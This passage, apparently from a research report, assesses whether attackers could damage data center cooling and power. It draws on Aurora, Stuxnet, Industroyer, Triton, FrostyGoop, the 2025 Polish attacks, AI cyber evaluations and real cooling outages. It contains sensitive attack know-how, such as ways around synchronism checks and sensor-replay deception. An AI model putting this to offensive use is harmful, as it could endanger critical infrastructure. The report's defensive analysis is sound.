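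If both voltages peak at V and are out of phase by an angle δ, their difference peaks at 2V sin(δ/2). This peak is zero when the voltages are in step, V at 60 degrees and 2V at 180 degrees, where one voltage is at its highest when the other is at its lowest. When the breaker closes, the difference drives a large current through the generator, and the resulting magnetic force pulls the rotor abruptly toward alignment with the grid. The rotor and engine are too heavy to change speed instantly, so the force strains the shaft and coupling.

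The voltage difference is greatest at 180 degrees out of phase, but the torque peaks closer to 120, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011). Torque depends on the timing of the current as well as its size, and at 180 degrees less of the current helps turn the shaft.

The damage also depends on the strength of the grid connection. EPRI compares the worst reconnection with a short circuit at the generator's terminals, which a generator should be able to survive. From its formulas, the ratio of the reconnection torque to the short-circuit torque is about 2.6 × g/(g + s), where g is the generator's opposition to a sudden current and s is that of the transformers, lines and grid beyond it. The reconnection is therefore about 2.6 times as severe as the short circuit if s is negligible, but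 milder if s is more than about 1.6 times g. The same attack could wreck one generator and only shorten the life of another.

Ordinary protection may react too late because engineers build in delays so that harmless disturbances don't shut the generator down. In EPRI's example, the generator is already 86 degrees out of step by the time a typical relay detects that it is running too fast, and the voltage difference is almost 1.4 times V.

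### The dispute over the test

Some people in the power industry accused the government of faking the test, according to a Wired article republished by the Kyiv Post as *Everything we know about Ukraine's power plant hack*. Zeller, who worked for the protective relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), instead lists safeguards that he says were missing, including a switch to stop the machine when it vibrated too much and a limit on the engine's speed. The most important was a synchronism check, which compares the voltages on both sides of a breaker and prevents it from closing unless they match. Zeller says the relay had this function, but the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. GE, another relay maker, also says the test assumed that attackers had defeated the check.

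In *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, published in Power Magazine in 2013, Weiss and three co-authors reply that the test reflected real conditions and that nobody disabled any synchronism-check relays. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because an intruder who controls a relay's settings might be able to turn the check off anyway. Zeller and EPRI also point out that an attacker could use a different breaker, farther from the generator. A check on the generator's own breaker would not detect this, because that breaker stays closed throughout.

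How an attacker would gain this control is a more serious question. They would have to know how the site is wired, reach the relay, get past its passwords and avoid alerting the operators. Weiss quotes a 2019 report in which Dragos, an industrial security company, called an Aurora-like result "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible" to achieve by manipulating equipment directly. But he also describes a 2016 demonstration in which a team from the company Mission Secure, unfamiliar with relays, took complete control of a modern SEL model and removed its ability to trip. A substation manager who knew these relays well helped develop the scenarios, so the demonstration is weak evidence of what outsiders could do alone.

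The physical danger can also arise by accident. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a power plant where a short circuit in a monitoring device bypassed the synchronism check, and the generator's breaker closed out of step.

Zeller recommends a synchronism check and a delay before closing on every breaker that could reconnect a generator. Owners can also add a second relay, with no communications link, that must permit closing too. Weiss and his co-authors consider dedicated protection devices essential. These devices, which they price at less than a few thousand dollars each, detect the separation and isolate the equipment before the grid is reconnected. Zeller thinks existing relays and good security are usually enough, and warns that an extra device can shut down a healthy generator by mistake. Detection can also fail if a separated generator happens to produce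 just what its remaining load needs, because its speed barely changes.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, sent utilities alerts about Aurora in 2007 and 2010 but did not require the devices. By 2013, only two utilities were installing them.

### Stuxnet's two attacks

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast, fragile rotors. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, reconstructs from Stuxnet's code how the malware tried to break the centrifuges. He found two separate attacks that used different controllers.

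The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. Natanz had a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess gas, and Stuxnet took over the controllers that ran it. The malware closed valves so that gas could enter a group of centrifuges but not leave. Langner believes it also miscalibrated the pressure sensors, so the relief valves stayed shut. Beforehand, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop to the control room, so both the operators and any alarm software would have received normal data.

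In 2009, the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version drove the rotors a third above their normal speed for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute, but the motors could run at up to 100,000, so the drives could carry out the harmful command.

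During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the normal control program, so any screen that showed rotor speed would have kept displaying the last value. Staff in the hall could probably have heard the machines slow down. Popular accounts often say that the malware replayed recorded readings during this attack too, but Langner calls this a misconception.

How much damage Stuxnet did is much less certain than how it worked. The Christian Science Monitor states as fact that it damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites officials who said these centrifuges broke at rates of up to 10 percent a year anyway. The institute also found that production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010. Langner notes that no outsider knows how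 many controllers were infected, and that the problems inspectors saw in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The 1,000 figure is best treated as an estimate of centrifuges lost during the period, some of them perhaps to ordinary wear.

Langner thinks the attackers held back. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Rotors that broke early, a few at a time, looked like the plant's usual problems.

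### What an attacker would need at a data center

Both operations depended on detailed knowledge of the target machines. The Idaho team had power engineers and a generator it could study for months, and Stuxnet's makers knew the valves, sensors and layout of a secret plant. Someone who finds a data center's controller on the internet has no comparable knowledge, although a maintenance contractor might.

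The attackers also had to deal with the machine's protection system, though not always by disabling it. Stuxnet's pressure attack took over the protection system, but its speed attack left it alone. That system could isolate a centrifuge that was already malfunctioning, but it did nothing to stop the overspeed that caused the malfunction.

Finally, the equipment had to be able to execute a command that would damage it. A breaker can close at any phase angle unless something blocks it, and the drives at Natanz could spin a rotor faster than it could withstand. The capacitor that Armis overheated in a small UPS failed for a similar reason. The usual defense is a hardwired trip, in which a sensor or switch is wired directly to the part that stops the machine. An intruder can't cancel the trip remotely because there is no networked software between the two.

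Generators are the data center equipment most similar to the Aurora machine. A standby generator that runs only while the grid is disconnected is a poor target, because an attacker has no second source to connect it to out of step. Many transfer switches also have a mechanical interlock that keeps the two sources apart. The risk is higher where generators run in parallel with one another or with the grid, and probably highest at a site that generates its own power all the time. A hardwired overspeed trip, which cuts the engine's fuel if it runs too fast, gives little protection because an Aurora attack does its damage at close to normal speed. Zeller's isolated second relay is a better defense. If a standby generator were destroyed, the computers would keep running until the grid failed, but replacing the generator could take many months.

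A rotary UPS stores its energy in a heavy flywheel. In designs whose rotating machine stays connected to the grid, an out-of-step reconnection could strain the shaft much as it did in the Aurora test. A flywheel driven too fast could also break apart, so its overspeed trip should not depend on the networked controller. No public test shows whether hostile commands could damage a rotary UPS.

Large chillers have powerful motors, and Weiss and his co-authors list data centers among the places where Aurora puts motors at risk. A motor that loses power keeps spinning and briefly produces a voltage of its own, which can be out of step with the supply when it returns. Relays that disconnect chiller motors during a voltage collapse, like those in the model of Zheng and colleagues, help only if they act before the supply returns. Many newer chillers and pumps have variable-speed drives, which shield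 the motor from the grid's timing by first converting the supply to direct current, but Zeller counts the drives themselves among the equipment at risk.

Pumps are a less promising target. Running one dry or against a closed valve can ruin it, but a hardwired flow or pressure switch can stop the motor first, and a pump is usually easier to replace than a generator. Stopping the motor still stops the flow of coolant, which leaves the accelerators dependent on spare pumps and their own protective shutdown.

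### Have such incidents already damaged data centers?

Weiss says data centers have been damaged. Apart from the British Airways outage, his main example is an American data center whose chiller motors were damaged when breakers at the local utility's substation repeatedly opened and closed. In Control Global's *Data centers have been damaged* (2018), he writes that this happened several times over a number of days and put one motor out of service for weeks.

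His most interesting evidence is that the controller's logs showed no breaker operation, while a mechanical counter on the equipment showed that the breaker had moved. An intruder who erased the logs would leave this discrepancy, but so would a faulty controller or a breaker that moved without a command from the controller. Weiss himself writes in Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020) that it was unclear whether the cause was malicious, unintentional or mechanical. Utilities also reclose breakers automatically after faults such as lightning strikes, so a line with repeated faults could produce several such events within days.

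Weiss doesn't name the data center or the utility, or give a date, so the account can't be checked. The damage is plausible, since the physics applies to motors and the damage can happen without anyone intending it. The evidence for an attack is weak. In Control Global's *Physics issues such as Aurora are not understood*, Weiss writes that an Aurora event becomes a cyber incident if somebody uses remote access to operate the relays. By that standard, this case doesn't yet count as one.

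Elsewhere he uses the term "cyber incident" more loosely. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* applies it to a 2023 cooling failure that began with a dip in the utility's voltage. Readers who take the term to mean an attack will overestimate how many attacks he has found.

The British Airways case has the same weakness. Weiss argues that the fault must have arisen inside the building, because the grid operators recorded no disturbance. He also argues that an intruder in the UPS network cards could have caused everything that happened, but so could someone working on the UPS. Realcomm's *Control System Cybersecurity & What It Means to Buildings* repeats his account almost word for word but leaves out his admission that the cause can't be settled.

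The mechanical counter in the chiller case was useful because nobody could alter it over the network. A data center that regularly compared such counters with its controller logs would at least know when the two disagreed, and could look for the cause while the evidence was fresh.

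## Whether industrial attack toolkits would work on data center equipment

Stuxnet's makers wrote it for one plant. Attackers have since built software that can send commands to classes of industrial equipment, some of which is also used in data centers. These tools could probably help an intruder stop a data center's pumps, fans or breakers. They would help much less with damaging accelerators, because none of them includes information about a particular site's cooling or power system.

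### Ukraine in 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours. They took over the operators' remote connections and used the companies' control software to open breakers at substations. They then wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of the converters that linked substation equipment to the network. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

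The attackers also scheduled shutdowns of UPS units through their remote management. According to CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, one unit powered a telephone exchange, and the attackers jammed phone lines at the same time. Other units powered servers. The companies therefore lost some of their communications and computers when they needed them to restore power.

The UPS shutdowns would be the easiest part of this attack to repeat in a data center. The attackers needed a login but no special malware, and in the break-ins that CISA reported in 2022, intruders often logged in with default passwords. However, the Ukrainian units supported phones and servers, not a hall of accelerators backed by redundant UPS modules.

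Opening the breakers took more preparation. CyOTE dates the first phishing emails to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing center, concluded in a joint analysis that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, not their tools.

### Four tools built for industrial equipment

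In December 2016, malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity for an hour. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the attackers had worked manually through the operators' screens, but Industroyer sent the commands automatically. It had modules for four common protocols, including IEC 61850, which many protective relays and switchgear controllers use. The same modules could send commands to compatible equipment in a data center's own substation.

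Another part of Industroyer was written only for certain Siemens relays, which it was meant to disable through a known flaw. Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted operators to restore power without the relays' protection, so that the equipment would be damaged. The relay attack failed because of errors in the code.

Triton is much more specific to one product. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used it against Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The controllers use a proprietary protocol that the attackers had to work out. FireEye, a security company that investigated, found that the intruders had been in the plant's network for almost a year before they reached the computer that programs the controllers. The controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to Triton's discovery.

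Triton's code would be useless in most data centers, though a site with its own gas-fired power plant might have similar safety controllers. The case is more relevant as a warning about protective equipment that engineers can reprogram over a network. A physical key on the Triconex controllers could have prevented the attackers from reprogramming them, but staff had left it in the position that allowed programming.

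US agencies disclosed Pipedream in April 2022, before anyone was known to have used it for an attack. The toolkit includes components for particular PLCs from Schneider Electric and Omron. Other components use Modbus, OPC UA (a common standard for exchanging industrial data) or CODESYS, software that runs on PLCs from hundreds of manufacturers. A data center's chiller or pump unit may contain such a PLC without the operator knowing, because the machine's maker chose it. Pipedream could help an intruder reprogram or disable the PLC, but the intruder would still have to work out which changes would harm the cooling.

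FrostyGoop, the malware used in the January 2024 attack on heating in Lviv, is technically the closest to a tool for attacking data center cooling. It can read and change registers on any Modbus device that it can reach and that accepts its commands. The attackers had probably entered the heating company's network nine months earlier. They also installed older firmware on the heating controllers, so operators could no longer monitor them. That step was specific to the controller product. The controllers then reported false measurements, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days, according to Dragos, which discovered the malware.

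Modbus doesn't define what most registers are for. The same register number could set the speed of one pump and an alarm limit on another. An attacker can often find what each register does in the manufacturer's manual, but still has to learn which pump cools which hall and what other equipment will do when that pump stops.

An attacker can learn more from BACnet devices, which often answer a query with a name such as "Chiller Plant B" and a list of their sensors and actuators, according to TrendAI. None of the four tools has a publicly documented BACnet module, although TrendAI's scan found 3,664 exposed BACnet devices and only 159 that used Modbus. The lack of a documented module is probably a small obstacle for a capable attacker, since BACnet is a published standard.

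### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The results show that the effect of disabling a controller depends heavily on the machine it controls.

At the farms, the attackers used default passwords to log in to the control equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes a different method of destruction for each product. The attackers installed corrupted firmware on Hitachi controllers and deleted files on controllers from the Polish company Mikronika. Some of the Hitachi devices could have checked the firmware's digital signature, but nobody had turned this function on. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

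The larger heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, had shown signs of intrusion since March. Security software blocked the attackers' attempt to erase the plant's computers.

At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people, the attackers did stop machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route but says similar networks are common in other countries. A data center with generators that support the grid might have a connection like this.

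The attackers explored the smaller plant's network for a week, then stopped three Siemens PLCs and set passwords to prevent staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

The attackers also connected to two ABB motor drives, with unknown results. They failed to connect to drives from Schneider Electric, probably because they hadn't fully studied how the Schneider drives were set up. Siemens, ABB and Schneider all supply data centers, where similar drives control pumps and fans.

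Staff first assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the shutdown by mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day, and the analysis took more than three months. Resetting the PLCs had sped up the recovery but erased their logs. A data center that restored its cooling controllers in the same way could lose the evidence needed to tell an attack from a fault.

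Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. ESET named Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group widely blamed for the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine. If ESET is right, the attackers had a decade of experience with power systems, so their quick success is weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do.

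The Iranian unit that France blames for the 2026 supermarket attacks has apparently targeted water, refrigeration and hydropower systems within three years. In the 2023 attacks on American water utilities, intruders used default passwords on PLCs from the Israeli manufacturer Unitronics.

### How much would carry over

Joe Weiss thinks shared protocols put data centers at serious risk. In comments quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DOE warn that hackers are gaining access*, he lists Modbus and BACnet among the insecure protocols in UPS units and building controls, and says a VPN doesn't solve the problem. The Polish attack gives this view some support, since the attackers got into much of the equipment with default passwords and didn't need a new software flaw.

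The opposing view is that an attacker with a tool that can deliver commands still needs to know which command will have the desired effect. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (Zografopoulos, Ospina et al., 2021) treats an attacker's knowledge and access as separate characteristics, and also covers whether an attack can be reproduced. An attacker can easily send the same Modbus command at another site, but it may not have the same physical effect there.

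| Attack | Access | Protocol | Process knowledge | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Phishing, then remote connections | The companies' own control software | 19 months from first phishing to blackout | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Industroyer, 2016 | Utility's internal network | Four common protocols | Substation's layout and device addresses | Attack on relays failed |
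| Triton, 2017 | Computer that programs safety controllers | Proprietary | Almost a year in the network before reaching that computer | Safety controllers shut the plant down |
| Pipedream, 2022 | No known attack | Modbus, OPC UA and CODESYS | User must supply it | Disclosed before known use |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Heating company's network | Modbus | About nine months between entry and attack | Modbus accepted commands without authentication |
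| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Wind farm and private mobile network | Siemens's own protocol | One week of exploration | Staff had backups of the programs |

Attackers spend time getting in, avoiding detection and waiting for the right moment as well as studying the plant, so the long periods in this table don't measure how long it takes to understand one. At the smaller Polish plant, only 11 days passed between the first recorded scan of the private mobile network and the shutdown, which suggests that physical effects don't always require months of study.

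How much an attacker needs to know depends mainly on the goal. At the Polish plant, finding and stopping the important PLCs was enough. Damaging a turbine would have required knowledge of its speed limits and protective equipment. Similarly, an attacker could interrupt an AI data center by stopping every cooling controller within reach, but ruining its accelerators would also require defeating the protective shutdown in the servers.

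Disabling the controllers might not even cause an outage. The wind farms kept running without theirs, and a well-designed cooling plant may also continue on its last settings. If it doesn't, a recovery like the one in Poland could come too late to keep a densely packed data hall from overheating.

A large AI site is easier for an intruder to learn when it repeats the same equipment. The Argonne design has 40 power pods, and if they are identical, an intruder who understands one understands them all. But the intruder would also need access to each pod's controls, so giving each pod its own network and passwords still helps.

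### Does AI make process knowledge cheaper?

Some of the information an attacker needs is in public manuals and standards, which an AI model can explain quickly. Other details, such as which valve serves which hall, are in the site's drawings and controller programs. A model can help interpret these, but someone has to obtain them first. Even complete drawings may not show how the plant will respond to an unusual command. Engineers often learn this by testing.

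Frenos, which sells OT security software, tested the planning stage of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the company gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out how to achieve specific objectives. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, succeeded in 36 percent.

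These results suggest that some models can turn information about a plant into a plausible plan, but they don't show that a model could collect that information or that the plans would work on real machines. Sabin notes that even a failed attempt can disrupt industrial equipment, because some of it reacts badly to unexpected traffic. An AI agent that misunderstood a data center's network might therefore cause an outage by accident before it learned how to cause the one it intended.

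Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, let AI agents operate equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents achieved every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they changed their approach when blocked. The test is better evidence than a written plan because the agents moved physical equipment. But moving a machine in a laboratory is easier than overheating a data hall that has spare pumps, local controls and staff on duty.

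*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on a separate project in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs used by water utilities and other industries.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack OT. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

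AISI warned in April that its simulations had no active defenders and didn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A real intruder in a data center would have to worry about both defenders and alarms.

Progress on IT networks has been faster still. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that follows many recommended security practices. Despite its name, it tests the ability to break into IT systems, not to operate energy equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, though AISI had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the models.

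GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per solution (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At that price, an attacker with access to such a model could afford to try attacking many companies. The result matters for OT because attacks on control systems usually begin on the IT network, the stage where Mythos Preview had failed in April. It provides little evidence about whether the model would know how to attack a chiller.

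Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. However, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. So far, AI appears to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In *Cyber chief*, a November announcement, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

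AI has probably already made unfamiliar plants easier to understand, though no public evaluation has measured this effect for a data center. Custom-designed cooling gives an operator less protection if a model can explain the design to an intruder who has the drawings. Files like those ShinyHunters claims to have taken from CyrusOne would then be useful to attackers with little engineering experience. Hardwired trips and manual controls would still work, because they don't depend on the attacker's ignorance of the plant.

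## Accidental cooling and power failures at cloud data centers

No publicly confirmed attack has stopped the cooling of a large data center, but software bugs, voltage dips and maintenance errors have. These accidents are the best evidence of what a harmful command could do to a working data center and how quickly staff could recover from it.

### A control-system bug in Tokyo

On August 23, 2019, servers overheated in one of the Tokyo "availability zones" of Amazon Web Services (AWS). A zone consists of one or more data centers, isolated from other zones so that a failure in one doesn't spread. AWS's own summary, *東京リージョン (AP-NORTHEAST-1) で発生した Amazon EC2 と Amazon EBS の事象概要* (2019), traces the failure to the software that ran the cooling equipment.

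The control software ran on several computers so that another could take over if one stopped. During a handover, the new computer exchanged information with the chillers, fans and temperature sensors to determine the state of the building. A bug in another company's code caused too many of these exchanges, and the control system stopped responding.

AWS's cooling equipment was designed to switch automatically to maximum cooling if the control system was lost. Most of it did, but in a small part of the data center it shut down instead. Staff then tried "purge" mode, which bypasses the control system and quickly blows hot air out of the building, but this also failed. Both fallbacks depended on the PLCs in the air handlers, and some of these had also stopped responding. Without the control system, staff could see little of what the plant was doing, so they had to inspect and reset the affected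 machines by hand.

Servers began switching off at 12:36 p.m. Staff restored the cooling at 3:21 p.m., and the vast majority of the affected servers and storage volumes were working by 6:30 p.m. AWS permanently retired some hardware and attributes the damage to both heat and the loss of power, but it does not give temperatures. The overheating also caused some requests to start new servers to fail for 90 minutes across the Tokyo region, not just in the affected zone.

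AWS disabled the kind of handover that had triggered the bug and began modifying the air handlers so that purge mode would work without the PLCs. The second change would also help against attackers, because an intruder who had reprogrammed the PLCs could otherwise block purge mode.

### Maintenance errors in Singapore and Illinois

The failure at an Equinix data center in Singapore on October 14, 2023, began during a planned upgrade, when a contractor mistakenly sent a signal that closed the valves on the chilled-water buffer tanks, according to Data Center Dynamics. These tanks hold a reserve of cold water for the cooling system. In a statement in ZDNET's *Equinix's data center system upgrade results in hours-long disruption at banks*, Equinix acknowledged that temperatures rose in some halls but gave no figures. Of these accidents, this one most resembles an attack, because the equipment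 correctly carried out a harmful command.

Two large banks, DBS and Citibank, lost services. TechSpot reports 810,000 failed attempts to access their platforms and 2.5 million failed payments and ATM transactions. Both banks tried to switch to backup data centers, but a misconfigured network stopped DBS and connection problems stopped Citibank. Much of the disruption therefore came from faults in the banks' backup arrangements, which someone attacking Equinix couldn't have counted on. DBS had all its services running again by the next morning.

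In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading on the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for more than 10 hours. The day before, staff and contractors preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather didn't follow the standard procedure for draining them, and this overloaded the cooling system, according to CyrusOne's statement in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025).

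The first repairs made the problem worse, according to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025). The temperature passed 100 °F (38 °C), but CME didn't move to its backup site near New York because early information suggested a short outage (Particle.news, *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage*). An attacker could exploit the same hesitation by letting the cooling recover briefly before stopping it again. Carrier Management mentions no damaged servers. CyrusOne later installed more backup cooling (Dey, 2025, *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports*).

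Industry executives told Bloomberg that the accident showed the danger of running a site without automatic controls that can override human mistakes. The building was about two decades old, and its staff handled critical functions by hand. Manual operation made the site more vulnerable to staff errors, but it probably also left fewer machines that a remote intruder could control. Automating those functions would reduce the risk from human error but increase the risk from intruders unless the operator also secured the new controls.

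### Voltage dips in Australia and the Netherlands

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Australia. The voltage dipped, and chillers at several of the buildings shut down. Some restarted automatically, but staff had to restart 13 by hand, according to Microsoft's account in Data Center Dynamics.

Two data halls had five running chillers and two spares, one more spare than an N+1 design. Control Global explains that all five failed to restart because their pumps didn't receive the signal to run. The sequence below comes from Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), which uses Microsoft's times. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

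| Time after the voltage dip | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | Five chillers fail to restart |
| 1 hour 49 minutes | Monitoring detects storage and database failures |
| 2 hours 34 minutes | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 2 hours 53 minutes | Microsoft decides to shut down equipment in the two halls |
| 11 hours 48 minutes | All but two of the SQL database servers are running again |

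Staff restarted the rooftop chillers one after another. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the loop was so hot that the chillers' self-protection blocked a restart. A larger team might have reached them in time. Only three people were on site that night, and Microsoft later raised the number to seven, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*. The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023) adds that the emergency procedures didn't cover an event of this kind. Microsoft planned to find a way to restart the most heavily loaded chillers first.

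Microsoft told Information Age that it shut down the equipment "by design, to protect data durability and infrastructure health". Heat still damaged some storage hardware. Some customers, including the Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, lost service completely. iTnews reports that so much storage was offline that every copy of some data was unavailable. After the storage came back, a cluster hosting more than 250,000 databases failed.

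A similar accident in the Netherlands started with an even smaller disturbance. On July 15, 2026, the utility's voltage dropped for three milliseconds, less than a sixth of an AC cycle on the European grid. A protective breaker on the utility side then tripped, and the data center lost cooling. Google Cloud (2026), which rented space there from another company, reports that three of its services were unavailable for a total of 14 hours and 55 minutes. The hall reached 44 °C, according to *Three milliseconds and 44 degrees*, a blog post by Everywan, a company that runs servers in data centers.

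The UPS keeps the servers running through a short power dip. Large chillers usually lack this backup, as in the model of Zheng and colleagues, so their controllers have to detect the return of power and restart the machines in the right order. The Australian accident shows that this restart logic can fail in several chillers at once. If an intruder altered the logic, the change would not be visible until the next disturbance, and the same is true of disconnected UPS batteries.

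### How common these failures are

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) presents the Uptime Institute's surveys of data center operators. Half of the operators surveyed in 2025 had suffered an outage in the previous three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. Among the 96 who gave the main cause of their most recent impactful outage, 45 percent named power. No other cause, including cooling, accounted for more than 14 percent. With so few answers, the figure for power could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the fall from 54 percent a year earlier may be due to chance.

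Operators who had power-related outages most often blamed the UPS (39 percent), followed by transfer switches and generators. Fewer than one in five blamed the controls. That figure may understate the role of controls, because an operator could record a software fault inside a UPS as a UPS failure.

In the survey, 92 percent of respondents said human error contributed at least slightly to their outages, most often because staff didn't follow procedures. Its list of ten severe outages in 2025 includes no attacks on buildings. Three were ransomware attacks on a retailer, a carmaker and a technology distributor, and the only cooling failure was the CyrusOne accident.

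These figures describe ordinary data centers much better than AI facilities. Donnellan and colleagues write that most large AI sites are too new for anyone to know how often or why they fail. Some builders copied the designs of cryptocurrency mines, which have little redundancy, though newer AI sites seem to have more.

CoreWeave, one of the largest companies that rent out accelerators, switched off some of its computers on November 20, 2026, to reduce heat after a cooling fault in one of its zones. The company reported the shutdown and a disruption to storage in a notice reproduced in outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). A power failure in the same zone had affected its services from October 22 to November 3, much longer than any of the cooling failures described above.

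### What an attacker could do that an accident can't

Spare equipment did not prevent any of these outages. In Tokyo, several control computers, redundant cooling systems and two fallback modes all failed in the same part of the building. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center, describes how a broken inverter in one UPS led to the shutdown of all three of its sets of chillers and water pumps. Its staff did not yet know why all three had stopped. An attacker with access to the controls could look for dependencies that main and spare equipment share.

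An attacker could also interfere with the recovery. Once AWS staff had reset the PLCs in Tokyo, the cooling came back and stayed on. An intruder still in the network could have stopped it again, or locked the PLCs with a password, as the attackers did at the Polish heat and power plant. Recovery from an attack could therefore take longer than it did in these accidents. Staff could prevent further interference by disconnecting the controllers and running the cooling equipment by hand, so the total delay would depend largely on how soon they suspected an attack.

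Operators might not suspect an attack for some time. Control Global reports that staff at the Saudi plant attacked with Triton treated an earlier shutdown as an equipment fault. They sent the safety modules to the manufacturer, which found nothing wrong because the malware was on a separate computer used to program them. The plant restarted with the malware still in place, and investigators discovered it only after another shutdown in August 2017. Control Global raises the possibility that the Australian failure was also malicious. The lightning strike and voltage dip make an accident far more likely, but an attack that coincided with a real disturbance would be hard to recognize.

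The recovery times for these accidents already reflect some bad timing. The Australian accident happened when only three people were on duty, and the one in Illinois happened on Thanksgiving. An attacker who chose a holiday, a heat wave or a day when a spare chiller is out for repair would therefore gain less than it might seem.

### Why a real attack might achieve less

The accidents that become public are the ones that redundancy failed to stop. If safeguards contained 990 of every 1,000 control faults, to use invented numbers, the public would see only the ten failures. Donnellan and colleagues run a confidential database of incidents at Uptime's member sites, and most of its entries didn't lead to outages. Public accidents therefore show what can happen after a harmful command gets past the safeguards, but not how often one would.

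Some of the weak points were also hard to find. Although both companies had full access to the plant, AWS didn't know that a handover could freeze its PLCs, and Microsoft didn't know that its pumps would miss their signal. An intruder would probably not have found either defect. The Singapore accident is a better guide to an attack, because closing those valves required only access and a basic knowledge of the plant. Even there, the contractor presumably knew which signal had gone out, which would have helped staff reverse it.

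AWS retired a small amount of hardware in Tokyo and Microsoft lost some storage components, but neither company reported widespread physical damage. Servers shut themselves down when they got too hot, or staff shut them down first. The same shutdowns would limit the damage from an attacker who controlled only the cooling, so the likely result would be an outage lasting hours and some ruined components.

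Even when the shutdown works, equipment can be damaged and recovery can take a long time. On May 7, 2026, several chillers failed at once in a single AWS data hall in Virginia. SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), a blog post from a database company, states that the resulting loss of power physically damaged some servers and storage. AWS took more than 20 hours to restore cooling to its previous level. Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange was largely unavailable for about eight hours and took another twelve to recover fully.

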